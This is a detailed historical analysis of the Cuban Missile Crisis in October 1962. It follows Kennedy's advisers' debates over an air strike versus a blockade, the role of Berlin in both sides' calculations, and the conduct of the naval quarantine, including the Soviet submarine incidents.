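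McNamara's rule created a strong incentive to strike early. A strike that was fairly safe on Saturday might be reckless a week later, even if Khrushchev did nothing hostile in between except finish the missile sites. Waiting for better information, consulting allies or giving Khrushchev time to back down therefore all risked making a strike more dangerous. The strike would have been preventive, meant to destroy the missiles before they became too dangerous to attack.

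But nobody knew how much time was left. Carter's experts thought the whole force could be operational within two weeks, and one missile much sooner. McNamara suspected two weeks was too long, since crews could set up this kind of missile in about six hours. He said pilots could attack on Saturday 20 October if Kennedy decided on Friday, or within hours in an emergency. The first R-12 regiment became ready that Saturday, though the warheads were still in a depot far from most of the launchers.

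Taylor saw a reason to wait. A strike would work best if photographs had located every missile and all of them were in the open, and he admitted that this conflicted with striking before any were ready. "No hurry in our book," he said that evening. The Chiefs also wanted to hit much more than the missiles. Naftali and Zelikow give the plans that their staff had prepared by 17 October, counted in sorties, or single flights by one aircraft:

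| Targets | Sorties |
|---|---|
| Missile and nuclear storage sites | 52 |
| The above, plus Il-28 bombers and MiG-21 fighters | 104 |
| The above, plus other aircraft, antiaircraft and cruise missiles, and missile boats | 194 |
| All military targets except tanks | 474 |
| All military targets, as a prelude to invasion | 2,002 |

Kennedy leaned toward the smallest strike because it would be easier to justify and less likely to widen the war. Bundy liked it for the same reason, and said the United States would be doing only what it had repeatedly warned it would do. The Chiefs would rather take no military action than strike the missiles alone, because Soviet or Cuban aircraft could then attack Florida. Taylor conceded that no strike would destroy everything.

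Any plan to bomb the missile sites depended on secrecy. Rusk wanted time to consult allies and perhaps contact Castro, but Kennedy said that warning the allies "is warning everybody." If he announced that he would bomb the sites in four days, the Soviets might announce in three that the missiles had warheads and that they would fire them if attacked. Robert Kennedy suggested announcing the discovery while aircraft circled overhead, ready to strike if the missiles moved, but Taylor replied that the crews would hide them too quickly. McNamara concluded that Kennedy should decide whether to strike before announcing anything, and that if he chose to strike, he should make no announcement beforehand.

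Diplomacy and surprise were almost incompatible, because giving Khrushchev a chance to withdraw the missiles would also give him time to finish or hide them. McNamara thought that approaching Khrushchev or Castro first would nearly rule out military action later. Dillon said that a public warning might force the Soviets to commit themselves to retaliation, whereas a quick strike might give them a chance to back off. Ball doubted that they would accept any ultimatum.

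Kennedy could not postpone the announcement for long either. McNamara guessed that members of Congress would know within about a week, and Kennedy thought he had two or three days. Bundy suggested explaining the meetings at the White House as "intensive budget review sessions." Kennedy kept to his schedule, including a campaign trip to Connecticut, so that nobody would notice anything unusual.

At the end of the first meeting, Kennedy seemed ready to act on McNamara's rule. "We're certainly going to do number one," he said, meaning an air strike on the missiles. According to Carter's record of that day, published by the CIA, Kennedy said the missiles had to go one way or another. He later chose a blockade, and by announcing it he gave up the chance of a surprise attack.

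### Whether Kennedy needed to draw the line

Kennedy can be blamed for much of this, since he arguably turned a militarily minor deployment into a crisis by promising in September not to allow it. His remark that he should have said "we don't care" is good evidence for this, and so is Bundy's view on 4 September that the United States would not have to act. McNamara warned that day that the promise could be used against the president, and six weeks later he was trying to invent an action that would satisfy it.

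The warnings also came too late to do what Robert Kennedy wanted. Bundy pointed out on 16 October that Khrushchev had almost certainly decided to send the missiles before he heard the warnings. The president wondered whether his mistake had been failing to speak before the summer. "They didn't change it," Dillon said of the Soviet decision. This is a fair reply, because Khrushchev could still have turned the ships around in September, but a warning before he had committed himself would have had a better chance of deterring him.

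Even if Kennedy had made no public statements, he would not have been free to ignore the missiles. Keating was already accusing him of concealment, and Rusk had said before the first statement that nuclear missiles in Cuba would require action. Congress then passed its own resolution on Cuba. Khrushchev could reasonably have taken Kennedy's silence as permission, and Kennedy would still have had to explain a secret nuclear base to frightened voters. He would have had more room to bargain, but some confrontation was likely.

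Kennedy's supporters can also reply that accepting the missiles would have invited a worse test. Robert Kennedy said on 16 October that if Khrushchev was willing to put missiles into Cuba after a warning, he would get into a war over something else in six months or a year. This was a guess, and it assumed that Khrushchev would treat one retreat as evidence about the next. Mercer and Press give reasons to doubt that leaders reason this way, while Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's findings give the fear some support. The fear is more plausible here than in most cases because Kennedy had named the weapon in advance and would have been retreating from an explicit promise.

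The September warnings probably did not create the crisis, but they made it much harder for Kennedy to end it by accepting the missiles.

### The speech of 22 October

Kennedy told the public about the missiles on television at 7 p.m. on 22 October. He said their purpose could be "none other than to provide a nuclear strike capability against the Western Hemisphere." He listed Washington, the Panama Canal, Cape Canaveral and Mexico City among the places within range of the medium-range missiles, and said the unfinished sites were for missiles that could reach as far north as Hudson Bay and as far south as Lima. Although he had said in private that it hardly mattered whether a missile came from the Soviet Union or from ninety miles away, in the speech he emphasized distance and the danger to the whole hemisphere, whose governments he was asking for support.

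In his address of 22 October, Kennedy (1962) emphasized Soviet defiance and deceit, and did not claim that the missiles had overturned the nuclear balance. He said the Soviets had defied the Rio Pact (the hemisphere's defense treaty), the United Nations Charter, the resolution of Congress and "my own public warnings to the Soviets on September 4 and 13." He quoted Moscow's assurance of 11 September and what Gromyko had told him in the White House, and called both false. He added that American missiles had never gone to another country "under a cloak of secrecy and deception," a careful way to distinguish Cuba from Turkey without mentioning the Jupiter missiles there.

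Kennedy also adopted part of McNamara's package. He said the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any country in the hemisphere as a Soviet attack, "requiring a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union." This made Moscow responsible for any launch by its crews in Cuba, which partly addressed McNamara's worry about who controlled the warheads. Kennedy warned that even victory in a nuclear war would be "ashes in our mouth," but said the country would not shrink from the risk if it had to face it.

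Kennedy described the missiles' secret arrival as an unjustified change in the status quo that the United States could not accept "if our courage and our commitments are ever to be trusted again." He then announced a naval quarantine of offensive weapons bound for Cuba and called on Khrushchev to withdraw the missiles.

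## Berlin in the calculations of both sides, October 1962

In his speech of 22 October Kennedy also warned the Soviet Union against hostile moves elsewhere, particularly against West Berlin. He had worried since 16 October that the Soviets would use a stronger position in Cuba to "squeeze us in Berlin," according to the University of Virginia Press transcript. On 19 October he told the Joint Chiefs that if it were not for Berlin and the allies who cared about it, the answer in Cuba "would be quite easy."

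### Why West Berlin needed a nuclear threat

West Berlin's more than two million people depended on roads, railways and air corridors that crossed about 110 miles of East German territory. The Western garrisons were far too small to hold the city against a Soviet attack. Zelikow (2018), in *"Documentary Evidence" and Llewellyn Thompson's Berlin/Cuba Assessment of Soviet Motives*, calls the city indefensible. The Western powers could resist a Soviet move only in ways that would lead to war, in which they would have to threaten to use nuclear weapons first.

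Khrushchev could hardly doubt that the United States would strike back if he attacked it. Kennedy's threat to defend West Berlin was harder to make believable, because he had to convince Khrushchev that Americans would start a nuclear war over a distant city, knowing that some Soviet weapons would reach their own cities. The threat was more believable if the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons and felt fairly safe. Missiles in Cuba could therefore weaken Kennedy's position in Berlin even if they left the American ability to retaliate intact. In Zelikow's view, Khrushchev wanted Americans to feel vulnerable enough to fear escalation and was not seeking a first-strike capability.

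On 18 October, Kennedy and his advisers discussed what would happen if the Soviets moved to take Berlin, according to Naftali and Zelikow's transcript. McNamara asked what "taking Berlin" would mean, given that American troops were there. Taylor said the troops would fight. "And they get overrun," Kennedy said. Robert Kennedy asked what would happen then, and Taylor answered that the United States would go to general war. When the president asked whether he meant a nuclear exchange, Taylor replied, "Guess you have to."

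Allied contingency plans were supposed to put several steps between a blocked road and a nuclear exchange. On 10 September Kennedy and his top advisers had approved a preferred sequence of military actions for a conflict over Berlin. According to Naftali and Zelikow, Rusk then urged the allied ambassadors in Washington to accept it, hoping that the Soviets would notice the allies' unity and step back. The Pentagon draft *Some Lessons from Cuba*, published by the State Department, outlines the sequence. The allies would first establish that Soviet action had endangered their vital interests. They would then apply political, economic and non-combat military pressure while preparing to fight, then fight without nuclear weapons, and finally use nuclear weapons.

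The United States and West Germany disagreed about what was worth fighting over. On 17 October Kennedy met Gerhard Schroeder, the West German foreign minister, without telling him about the missiles. Schroeder worried that East Germany would start requiring visas from civilians traveling to West Berlin by land. He argued that accepting visas would concede a right to refuse them, and that the Western powers would then find it hard to reject similar paperwork for their soldiers. Kennedy asked whether they could justify "fighting our way up the autobahn because they won't give a visa." Schroeder also doubted that the Soviets meant to force a crisis by the end of the year. Naftali and Zelikow point out that the West Germans played down the danger to argue for a tough stand, while the Americans stressed it to argue for flexibility.

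An unsigned White House paper of 19 October, *The Defense of Berlin if Cuba is Blockaded*, was more pessimistic. Its author called the contingency plans "slow and incomplete" and thought only the United States and West Germany were firmly committed to defending Berlin. The author expected that if Khrushchev answered a blockade of Cuba with one of Berlin, Europeans would partly blame the Americans and the city's morale would probably crack, and wrote that "no one would fight a nuclear war for a dying city." The author concluded that to hold Berlin, Kennedy would have to abandon the gradual approach and confront Khrushchev with a nuclear choice very early.

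### The meeting with the Joint Chiefs on 19 October

Kennedy explained his dilemma to the Chiefs before asking for their advice. In the transcript by Naftali and Zelikow, he said that attacking Cuba would give the Soviets "a clear line to take Berlin." He had in mind 1956, when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising while Britain and France were attacking Egypt. He expected the allies, who thought Americans had a fixation about Cuba, to blame "the trigger-happy Americans who lost Berlin." If the Soviets took the city by force, his only choice would be to fire nuclear weapons, which he called "a hell of an alternative."

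Kennedy saw little safety in the other options. If he blockaded Cuba, the Soviets would probably blockade Berlin and say he had started it. If he did nothing, he expected them to finish the missiles over the next two or three months and press him on Berlin anyway. The one advantage of waiting was that the Europeans would then be on his side.

Taylor replied that American strength in Berlin rested on "the credibility of our response," which would suffer if the United States did not respond in Cuba. Kennedy agreed at once, but said the question was what kind of response. Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, wanted an immediate attack and did not think it would lead to the loss of Berlin. He said there would be no reprisal if Kennedy simply repeated that the United States would fight for the city. In his view, weakness in Cuba would make Khrushchev "push on Berlin and push real hard."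 He cited the precedent of Lebanon, where American marines had landed unopposed in 1958.

Kennedy did not believe this. He said the Soviets could no more let him destroy their missiles and "kill a lot of Russians and not do anything" than he could ignore the missiles. Lebanon was a poor precedent because the marines had killed no Soviet soldiers there. Taylor expected some reprisal to save face, but thought that hitting Berlin would be at least as dangerous for the Soviets after an American strike as before it.

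Earle Wheeler, the Army chief of staff, tried to separate the two problems. He said the United States had an acceptable military solution in Cuba but not in Berlin, and that Berlin, unlike Cuba, might have a political and economic solution. He favored attacking Cuba. If the Soviets then surrounded Berlin without storming it, he thought the city could hold out for a long time while the West gradually cut off trade with the Soviet bloc. Wheeler's plan avoided an early decision about using nuclear weapons, but it depended on the patience of West Berliners, which the White House paper predicted would run out.

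The Chiefs worried about how Khrushchev would judge American resolve over the following months, while Kennedy worried about what Khrushchev might feel obliged to do within days of losing several hundred men. Both concerns were reasonable, and together they favored getting the missiles out without killing Soviet soldiers, which a blockade had at least a chance of achieving. Llewellyn Thompson, who had been ambassador in Moscow until that summer, had taken a similar position on 18 October. He said the best argument for a strike was that Khrushchev would find it very convincing in Berlin, but he still preferred a blockade.

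Kennedy kept planning for a Soviet reprisal after he chose the blockade. He met the Berlin planning group a few hours before his speech on 22 October. According to the History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out*, he checked at that meeting that the Chiefs had issued new orders for American personnel at the Jupiter bases in Turkey not to fire without his personal authorization, even if the Soviets attacked them in response to American action in Cuba.

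### Khrushchev's warnings and his restraint

Khrushchev had given the Americans plenty of reason to expect trouble in Berlin that autumn. On 6 September he told Udall, the American interior secretary, that he would do nothing until November "out of respect for your President," but would then sign the peace treaty with East Germany. He said that if the United States wanted to resist, it would have to start a war, and "nowadays that course is insanity." Zelikow notes that Khrushchev said much the same to the West German ambassador the following week and wrote to Kennedy about it on 28 September. Zelikow also cites Gromyko, who told Kennedy on 18 October that the Western military presence in West Berlin was "a rotten tooth which must be pulled out."

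Moscow also had fresh evidence that Kennedy's fears for Berlin were holding him back in Cuba. In a telegram of 18 October, Dobrynin reported on a closed State Department briefing for American editors. Officials there had said that intervening in Cuba would bring Soviet countermeasures, particularly in West Berlin.

Dobrynin proposed using this fear after Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba. His *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to the USSR MFA* (1962), sent on 23 October, suggested hinting to Kennedy "in no uncertain terms" at reprisals in West Berlin. The first step could be to block the ground routes but leave the air routes open, to avoid a quick confrontation. He also advised against hurrying.

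Vasily Kuznetsov, a deputy foreign minister, made a similar suggestion in Moscow. Oleg Troyanovsky, Khrushchev's foreign policy aide, recalled three decades later that Khrushchev reacted angrily and said he could do without such advice. Notes of the Presidium's meeting on 22 and 23 October, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 60* (1962), neither confirm nor contradict this. The first agenda item was what to do next "in regard to Cuba and Berlin," but none of the recorded remarks concern Berlin. Kuznetsov's were about a government statement and instructions for the United Nations. The notes are so brief that whoever took them could easily have left out a rejected proposal.

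The best evidence for Khrushchev's refusal is that the roads to Berlin stayed open. *Concessions?* (The Spectator, 26 October 1962) noted that many people expected a retaliatory blockade but that there was no sign of one.

Khrushchev had good reasons to leave Berlin alone, even though he had the local advantage there and the Americans had overwhelming conventional strength around Cuba. Kennedy had declared access to the city a vital interest, and closing the roads would have set the allied plans in motion. *Some Lessons from Cuba*, a paper drafted by Pentagon officials, argued that neither side could expect to control a conflict over Berlin as tightly as the one in Cuba. Khrushchev would have been adding a second nuclear crisis to the first before he had finished the missiles meant to strengthen his position. Thompson had pointed out on 18 October that for four years Khrushchev had been reluctant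 to gamble on Berlin.

### Whether Berlin was a Soviet motive

Thompson thought the missiles explained why Khrushchev had put off the Berlin question until after the American elections. "It seems to me it is all related to this," he said on 18 October. On 24 October he drafted a message telling the NATO allies that the deployment was "probably primarily geared to showdown on Berlin." British intelligence analysts reached the same conclusion. It was also convenient for Washington because, as Kennedy had told the Chiefs, Europeans cared about Berlin and "don't give a damn about Cuba."

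Zelikow thinks Thompson was right. He acknowledges that no known document records Khrushchev explaining the connection, but argues that the timing is hard to explain otherwise. The missiles were due to be largely ready in November, and Soviet officials kept saying they would settle Berlin in November. The same men ran both policies and sometimes discussed them at the same meeting. On 1 July, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol No. 39* (1962), the Presidium took up Berlin for the first time in months and discussed replacing Western troops there with United Nations forces. It also reviewed the schedule of shipments to Cuba and a speech in which McNamara had proposed aiming American nuclear weapons at Soviet forces rather than cities. Zelikow says the timing could be a coincidence only if Soviet leaders did not understand what they were doing.

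Other historians are unconvinced. Don Munton and David Welch, whom Zelikow quotes, consider Berlin "by far the least plausible" explanation because, they say, no testimony or document suggests it. Svetlana Savranskaya and Barton Bernstein also point to the lack of documents. There is at least one piece of testimony, though it is weak. Rusk wrote in his memoirs that an unnamed senior Russian had told him the missiles were meant to provide extra leverage on Berlin after the elections. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali take an intermediate view, in which Khrushchev at first saw the missiles as a remedy for many problems and Berlin became more important to him over the summer.

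Zelikow's choice between connection and coincidence leaves out some possibilities. Khrushchev wanted to avoid trouble before the American elections, which is enough to explain why both plans pointed to November. The threats over Berlin may also have served the plan for Cuba, rather than the reverse, since he told Novotny that he had talked about Berlin to distract attention from Cuba. The threats stopped after the crisis, but this does not prove much either, because he may have dropped them after losing his leverage, or because he had just come close to a nuclear war and did not want to risk one again.

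The case for Berlin as the original motive is weaker. Zelikow stresses that on 12 May Khrushchev was furious about an American article describing Kennedy's readiness to use nuclear weapons over Berlin, and that Khrushchev himself said he thought of the missiles the following week. But Garthoff reports that Khrushchev had already raised the idea with Mikoyan in late April or early May. If so, the idea came before this outburst, though perhaps not before the article. Zelikow regards the defense of Cuba as mainly a cover story. Yet on 22 October Khrushchev told the Presidium, in private, that "we wanted to intimidate and restrain the USA" over Cuba. He had little need of a cover story with colleagues who had approved the plan, though he may already have been justifying himself.

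Fursenko and Naftali's account fits this evidence best. By September Khrushchev was probably counting on the missiles to help him in Berlin, but nobody has shown that he sent them for that purpose.

### Inferring purpose from the missiles

The missiles could deter an invasion of Cuba, threaten American bombers, make Kennedy more cautious over Berlin, or be traded for the Jupiters. American officials had to guess which use Khrushchev intended, and some of their reasoning was poor. Thompson argued on 18 October that if the missiles were easy to hide in the woods, the Soviets must have left them visible because they wanted to negotiate. In fact the missiles were very hard to hide, and Statsenko's men had tried and failed.

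Dobrynin guessed in a report on 23 October that some of Kennedy's advisers expected a crisis over Berlin by the end of the year and preferred to confront Moscow first over Cuba, where geography favored the United States. He thought these advisers had won the argument. The White House recordings suggest, however, that Berlin mostly made Kennedy more hesitant to use force in Cuba.

Whatever Khrushchev's reason for sending the missiles, Kennedy could reasonably fear that he would exploit them over Berlin if they stayed in Cuba. Even if Khrushchev had decided in May to send them only to protect Castro, they would have been just as useful in a dispute over Berlin in November, without being moved. Kennedy was wrong, however, to think a blockade of Cuba would probably bring a blockade of Berlin. The mistake may have made the crisis less dangerous, because the same fear of losing Berlin was one of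 his main reasons for not bombing the missile sites.

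## The naval quarantine, 20 to 26 October

Kennedy chose the blockade on the afternoon of Saturday 20 October. He expected the Soviets to retaliate against Berlin whether he blockaded Cuba or bombed it, so his choice also depended on how many missiles an attack would miss, how many Soviet soldiers it would kill, and what he could do next if a blockade failed.

### Blockade or air strike

According to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962), McNamara presented the case for a blockade but acknowledged that it would take a long time to get rid of the missiles, would cause serious political trouble at home, and might make the United States look weaker abroad. In its favor, he said it would upset the allies least and would avoid a surprise attack, which he considered contrary to American tradition. He added that it would avoid a sudden blow that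 might provoke the Soviet Union into steps leading to general war.

McNamara did not expect the blockade to remove the missiles by itself. He wanted to follow it with negotiations and thought the United States would have to offer something in return. He was prepared to give up the American missiles in Turkey and Italy, and possibly to accept a time limit on the use of Guantánamo. He opposed an ultimatum threatening an air attack because he thought it was too risky.

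The alternative was an air strike, which the group called the Bundy plan. Robert Kennedy told the president that Bundy, Taylor and the Joint Chiefs supported it, as did Dillon and McCone with minor variations. Taylor argued that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles, because the Soviets would soon camouflage them too well to find. When Rusk asked whether the United States dared to attack missiles that were ready to fire, Taylor said leaving them in place was the greater risk. Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter and adviser, denied that it was the last chance, arguing that a blockade would end the build-up if the Soviets did not try to break through it.

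McNamara replied that a strike would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best. If it destroyed the same share of the 24 R-12 launchers, eight would survive, and the Soviets might fire from them. The Chiefs' plan involved 800 sorties and would kill several thousand Soviet personnel. McNamara thought it would probably lead to an invasion.

Several advisers wanted a blockade followed quickly by a strike. McCone proposed giving the Soviets 72 hours to dismantle the missiles and destroying them from the air if they did not. Robert Kennedy also liked a short wait before a strike, because it would avoid comparisons with Pearl Harbor. Stevenson, at the other extreme, wanted to offer at the outset to withdraw the American missiles from Turkey and evacuate Guantánamo. The president sharply rejected giving up Guantánamo because he thought it would show that the United States had been frightened out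 of its position. He was willing to discuss the missiles in Turkey, but only later.

Kennedy adopted part of each camp's proposal. He approved the blockade without a public deadline and ordered preparations for an air strike by Monday or Tuesday. He wanted the strike to hit only the missiles and their sites. But CIA records show that he and a few advisers agreed the next morning that it must also hit the airfields and some antiaircraft sites, and that military action must include an invasion. This ruled out the small, easily justified strike he had favored all week and made the blockade more attractive as a first step.

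At the same meeting on 21 October, McNamara and Taylor gave Kennedy a 90 percent figure for the strike. It is unclear from McCone's short note whether this was the chance of destroying every missile or the share they expected to destroy. They did tell Kennedy that they could not guarantee destroying all the missiles. Taylor still recommended attacking the next morning without warning. Eisenhower, whom McCone consulted that day, agreed that surprise would work best militarily but opposed it because it would give other countries an excuse to do the same.

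Congressional leaders were harder to persuade. Kennedy briefed them two hours before his speech on 22 October, and Senator Richard Russell demanded stronger action. Senator William Fulbright called the blockade the worst of the alternatives. He argued that stopping a Soviet ship was an act of war against the Soviet Union, while an attack on Cuba was only an attack on Cuba, which had no defense pact with Moscow. Fulbright had a point, because Khrushchev had refused to publish a treaty and so was free not to treat an attack on the island as an attack on the Soviet Union, as CIA estimators had also noticed. Kennedy replied that killing large numbers of Soviet soldiers would be more provocative than confronting a ship. He probably had the better argument, since Khrushchev could order a ship to turn around, as he soon did, but could not undo the deaths of soldiers.

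### What the blockade could not reach

Vice President Johnson, who preferred an unannounced strike, complained that a blockade meant locking the barn after the horse had gone. The intelligence agencies likewise wrote in an estimate of 20 October that even the strictest blockade would leave the Soviets able to fire the missiles already in Cuba.

By then all the R-12s and their warheads had arrived, along with bombers, antiaircraft missiles, tactical nuclear weapons and most of the Soviet troops. American analysts never saw more than 33 of the 42 R-12s. George Ball did not know that the warheads had arrived. He hoped photographs might show there were none in Cuba, in which case a blockade could keep the missiles useless by keeping warheads out.

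The main weapons the blockade kept out were the R-14s, the longer-range missiles intended for 16 of the 40 planned launchers. Their warheads had reached Cuba, but none of the missiles had. The blockade therefore prevented a substantial part of the shift in the nuclear balance but did not reverse the part that had already happened.

Work on the R-12 sites continued throughout the week. The table gives the number of launchers that American analysts thought were ready, based on the daily reports published by the CIA. The figures for 25 and 26 October follow from the dates the analysts gave for each site. From 20 October, "fully ready" meant that crews could fire a first salvo within about eight hours and a second salvo four to six hours later.

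| Date | R-12 launchers judged ready |
|---|---|
| 18 and 19 October | 8, within 18 hours of an order |
| 20 October | 4 fully ready, and up to 16 in an emergency |
| 21 October | 8 |
| 22 and 23 October | 16 |
| 24 October | 8 |
| 25 October | 16 |
| 26 and 27 October | 20 |
| 28 October | 24 |

The drop on 24 October was a correction, made because analysts had decided that two sites would not be ready until the 25th. They later gave one of these sites another day, probably because of heavy rain. Their final figure was close to Statsenko's report that all 24 launchers were ready by 27 October. They overestimated how quickly the missiles could be fired, since most of his units would have needed 14 to 16 hours. But they were right that Kennedy would face a larger ready force at the end of the week than at the beginning.

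The Soviets could also have tried to fly in more warheads. CIA analysts calculated that a Tu-114 airliner could carry up to ten nonstop from northern Russia to Cuba. On 20 October McNamara said that the United States should shoot down any aircraft known to be carrying warheads. Three days later he admitted that the forces enforcing the blockade could not intercept aircraft and would not try to for the time being.

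### The law and the line

A blockade is traditionally an act of war. Rusk suggested calling this one a "quarantine," and Kennedy used that word to present it as a limited measure against offensive weapons. Food and, for the moment, oil could still go to Cuba. Ball had wanted to stop oil from the start, but Rusk objected that this would blur the difference between removing the missiles and bringing down Castro.

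Even under the new name, stopping foreign ships on the high seas needed a legal basis. The administration relied on the Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body that could authorize collective action under the Rio Pact, to provide it. Senator Leverett Saltonstall asked Kennedy on 22 October whether the quarantine would be lawful if the OAS refused to support it. Kennedy said it probably would not be, but that he would go ahead anyway.

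On 23 October the OAS approved the American resolution by 19 votes to none, according to the Navy Department Library's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*, which reproduces the Navy's official report. Uruguay abstained because its delegate had no instructions, but added its support two days later. Kennedy signed the proclamation that evening, and the quarantine took effect at 10 a.m. Washington time on 24 October. By waiting for the vote and then until the next morning, Kennedy gave the Soviet government a day and a half after his speech to decide what its ships should do.

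The Navy drew its first line along an arc 500 miles from the eastern tip of Cuba, beyond the reach of Il-28 bombers based there. Twelve destroyers were to hold the line, with cruisers, the aircraft carrier Essex and patrol planes behind them. A destroyer would first signal a ship to stop, using flags, lights, radio and messages in Russian over loudspeakers. If the ship kept going, the destroyer would fire across its bow and then, if necessary, at nonvital parts of the ship. A boarding party would check the papers and cargo. The Navy had orders to destroy the ship if its crew put up organized resistance.

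### The meeting at the line that never happened

On the morning of 24 October, Kennedy's advisers thought the first clash was about to begin. McNamara told them that two Soviet freighters, the Kimovsk and the Gagarin, would reach the quarantine line around noon with a submarine between them. The Kimovsk had large hatches, which made it a likely missile carrier.

The transcript published by the National Security Archive shows how little Kennedy and his advisers knew. McCone passed on a report that six Soviet ships in "Cuban waters" had stopped or turned back. Kennedy wanted to know whether the ships were arriving in Cuba or leaving it, which Rusk said "makes some difference." When the news became clearer, Kennedy ordered the Essex to leave the Kimovsk alone and give the Soviet ships time to turn around. Rusk later said of that morning, "We were eyeball to eyeball, and the other fellow just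 blinked."

Dobbs (2008) plotted the ships' positions in *One Minute To Midnight* and showed that the Kimovsk and the Gagarin were in fact more than 500 nautical miles from the line that morning and already heading home. Khrushchev had ordered ships carrying weapons to turn back on the morning of 23 October, soon after Kennedy's speech. An American naval officer later put the turn at 3 a.m. Washington time that day. CIA analysts put it at about midday, still before Kennedy signed the proclamation.

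McNamara's ship positions came from dead reckoning, which estimates where a ship is from its last known position, course and speed, and is wrong if the ship has turned around. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had received inconclusive signs of the change of course overnight. By Dobbs's account, it did not inform the Navy's plotting room in the Pentagon until 10:40 a.m. The plotting room had received an earlier report at about 9 a.m., but it was also inconclusive, and nobody passed it on to McNamara. Later that day McCone noted reports that the Kimovsk had turned around when a Navy ship confronted it. Robert Kennedy told a similar story in his memoir, and many historians repeated it.

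Khrushchev did back away, but he made that decision in Moscow, not during a standoff between ships. The difference matters because the legend suggests that he yielded to a well-timed show of force at sea. Dobbs, in a paper for the United States Institute of Peace, agrees with an earlier argument that Kennedy's aides came to believe their own propaganda about their skill at "crisis management" and at sending carefully measured signals.

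Khrushchev let five ships that were close to Cuba continue to port, since the US Navy had little chance of catching them. One was the Aleksandrovsk, which docked at dawn on 23 October with a cargo of nuclear warheads. Tankers and ships with civilian cargo also kept going. Dobbs writes that Khrushchev recalled 16 missile-carrying ships, which probably overstates how many carried missiles. CIA analysts also counted 16 dry cargo ships that had turned back, but they suspected only three of carrying ballistic missiles.

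### The ships that the Navy stopped

With the suspected missile carriers gone, the administration had to decide whether to stop any ship. Ball argued on 24 October that there was no need to intercept the remaining ships. Admiral Claude Ricketts, the Navy's second-ranking officer, answered that it would look bad to declare a blockade and then not intercept a ship. The group eventually agreed with him.

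In the first encounter, early on 25 October, the destroyer Gearing challenged the Soviet tanker Bucharest, whose crew gave its name and destination. The tanker dipped its colors, the Americans said "Good morning" in Russian, and the Soviet crew thanked them. The Navy photographed the deck, saw no cargo, and let the Bucharest continue to Havana. At the ExComm meeting that morning McNamara wanted to board the tanker after all, but the group decided against it. That night the Navy also let through an East German cruise ship carrying passengers.

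By then Kennedy had ordered that the first ship boarded not be from the Soviet bloc. The Navy settled on the Marucla, a Lebanese freighter under Soviet charter, and spent much of 25 October looking for it. Sailors misread its name, one destroyer followed the East German ship by mistake, and a false report said that the Marucla had turned around. Men from the destroyers Pierce and Joseph P. Kennedy boarded it at 7:50 the next morning. They found trucks, sulfur, newsprint and asbestos, opened one hold that contained some questionable instruments, and left after half an hour.

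Bundy told Ball by telephone that he wanted the boarding announced at once to "restore our credibility," according to the transcript in the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*. The same day a Swedish ship, apparently also under Soviet charter, refused to stop for a destroyer and sailed on to Havana. The quarantine had its main effect before it began, and by the end of 26 October the Navy had searched one ship and found no weapons.

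### The nuclear alert and the submarines

Kennedy controlled the surface ships fairly closely, but he had less control over the forces he had put on alert. An hour before his speech, the Joint Chiefs raised American forces worldwide to Defense Condition (DEFCON) 3, the middle level on a scale in which 1 means war. They exempted the forces in Europe, which took quieter precautions. On 24 October the Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2, one step short of war. Without instructions from Kennedy to do so, its commander, General Thomas Power, announced this to his units in an uncoded message that Soviet listeners could understand.

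The alert made American bombers much harder to destroy on the ground and showed Khrushchev how dangerous the situation had become. But it also brought far more weapons close to use and increased the chance that someone would misread an accident. Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook what was probably a bear climbing the fence for a saboteur, shot at it and raised the alarm. The wrong alarm sounded at an airfield in Wisconsin, where pilots of nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off until an officer stopped them.

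The greatest danger at sea came from Soviet submarines. Khrushchev had told four submarines near the line to stay there, and the Americans did not know that each carried a nuclear torpedo. The Navy's first priority was to protect its own ships. On 23 October McNamara asked for a way to signal a submerged submarine to surface, and a vice admiral suggested practice depth charges, which were too small to damage the hull. The State Department sent Moscow a description of the signal that night.

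"We don't want to have the first thing we attack as a Soviet submarine," Kennedy said the next morning, according to the National Security Archive transcript. "I'd much rather have a merchant ship." McNamara answered that holding back would be extremely dangerous, because an American ship could easily be lost if Washington restricted the commander on the scene. He planned to have helicopters harass the submarine until it moved away, but admitted there were "many, many uncertainties."

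One of them was whether the submarine's crew knew about the signal. Alexis Johnson, the State Department official who had sent the message, had received no acknowledgment from Moscow. McNamara nevertheless said he was sure the message had reached the submarine, but he was wrong. Dobbs reports that nobody told the crews about the signal, and they were alarmed to hear depth charges exploding around them. The Essex group eventually forced one of the submarines, B-130, to the surface.

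By 26 October the Navy had identified three such submarines in the quarantine area. The worst known incident came the next day, when American destroyers dropped signaling charges near a fourth, B-59. Vadim Orlov, an officer aboard, recalled decades later that the exhausted captain, who could not contact Moscow, thought war might have begun and ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. Orlov said that Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on the submarine, helped calm the captain down. Other submariners have questioned parts of the story, so it is unclear how close the captain came to firing. But a few officers under great strain could have used a nuclear weapon without hearing from Khrushchev, while Kennedy was trying to avoid attacking any submarine.

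### Pressure on the missiles already in Cuba

Turning back ships was easier for Kennedy than compellence, which required getting Khrushchev to order his own men to dismantle the missiles already in Cuba. A blockade could not remove those missiles. CIA estimators had predicted on 20 October that a blockade would put the Soviets under no immediate pressure to respond with force. This was its great advantage, but it also let Khrushchev wait.

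On 25 October a planning group under ExComm concluded, in a paper published by the State Department, that the Soviets wanted to draw the United States into negotiations and obtain a standstill, so that the missile bases would gradually become part of the status quo. The group thought Khrushchev was very unlikely to withdraw the missiles without major American concessions. But if he believed that an American attack was almost certain, they thought he might offer to dismantle the bases in return for something that would save face, though they found it hard to see how he could time such an offer.

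The quarantine could make that fear credible because it publicly committed Kennedy to the risk of challenging Soviet ships while leaving him free to tighten the blockade, bomb the sites or invade. Meanwhile the Navy had gathered 448 fighter and attack aircraft within reach of Cuba, and McNamara told Kennedy on 23 October that an invasion would need seven days' notice. The blockade therefore gave both American forces and the Soviet missile crews time to prepare. It also gave Khrushchev time to consider a retreat before any of his soldiers had died.

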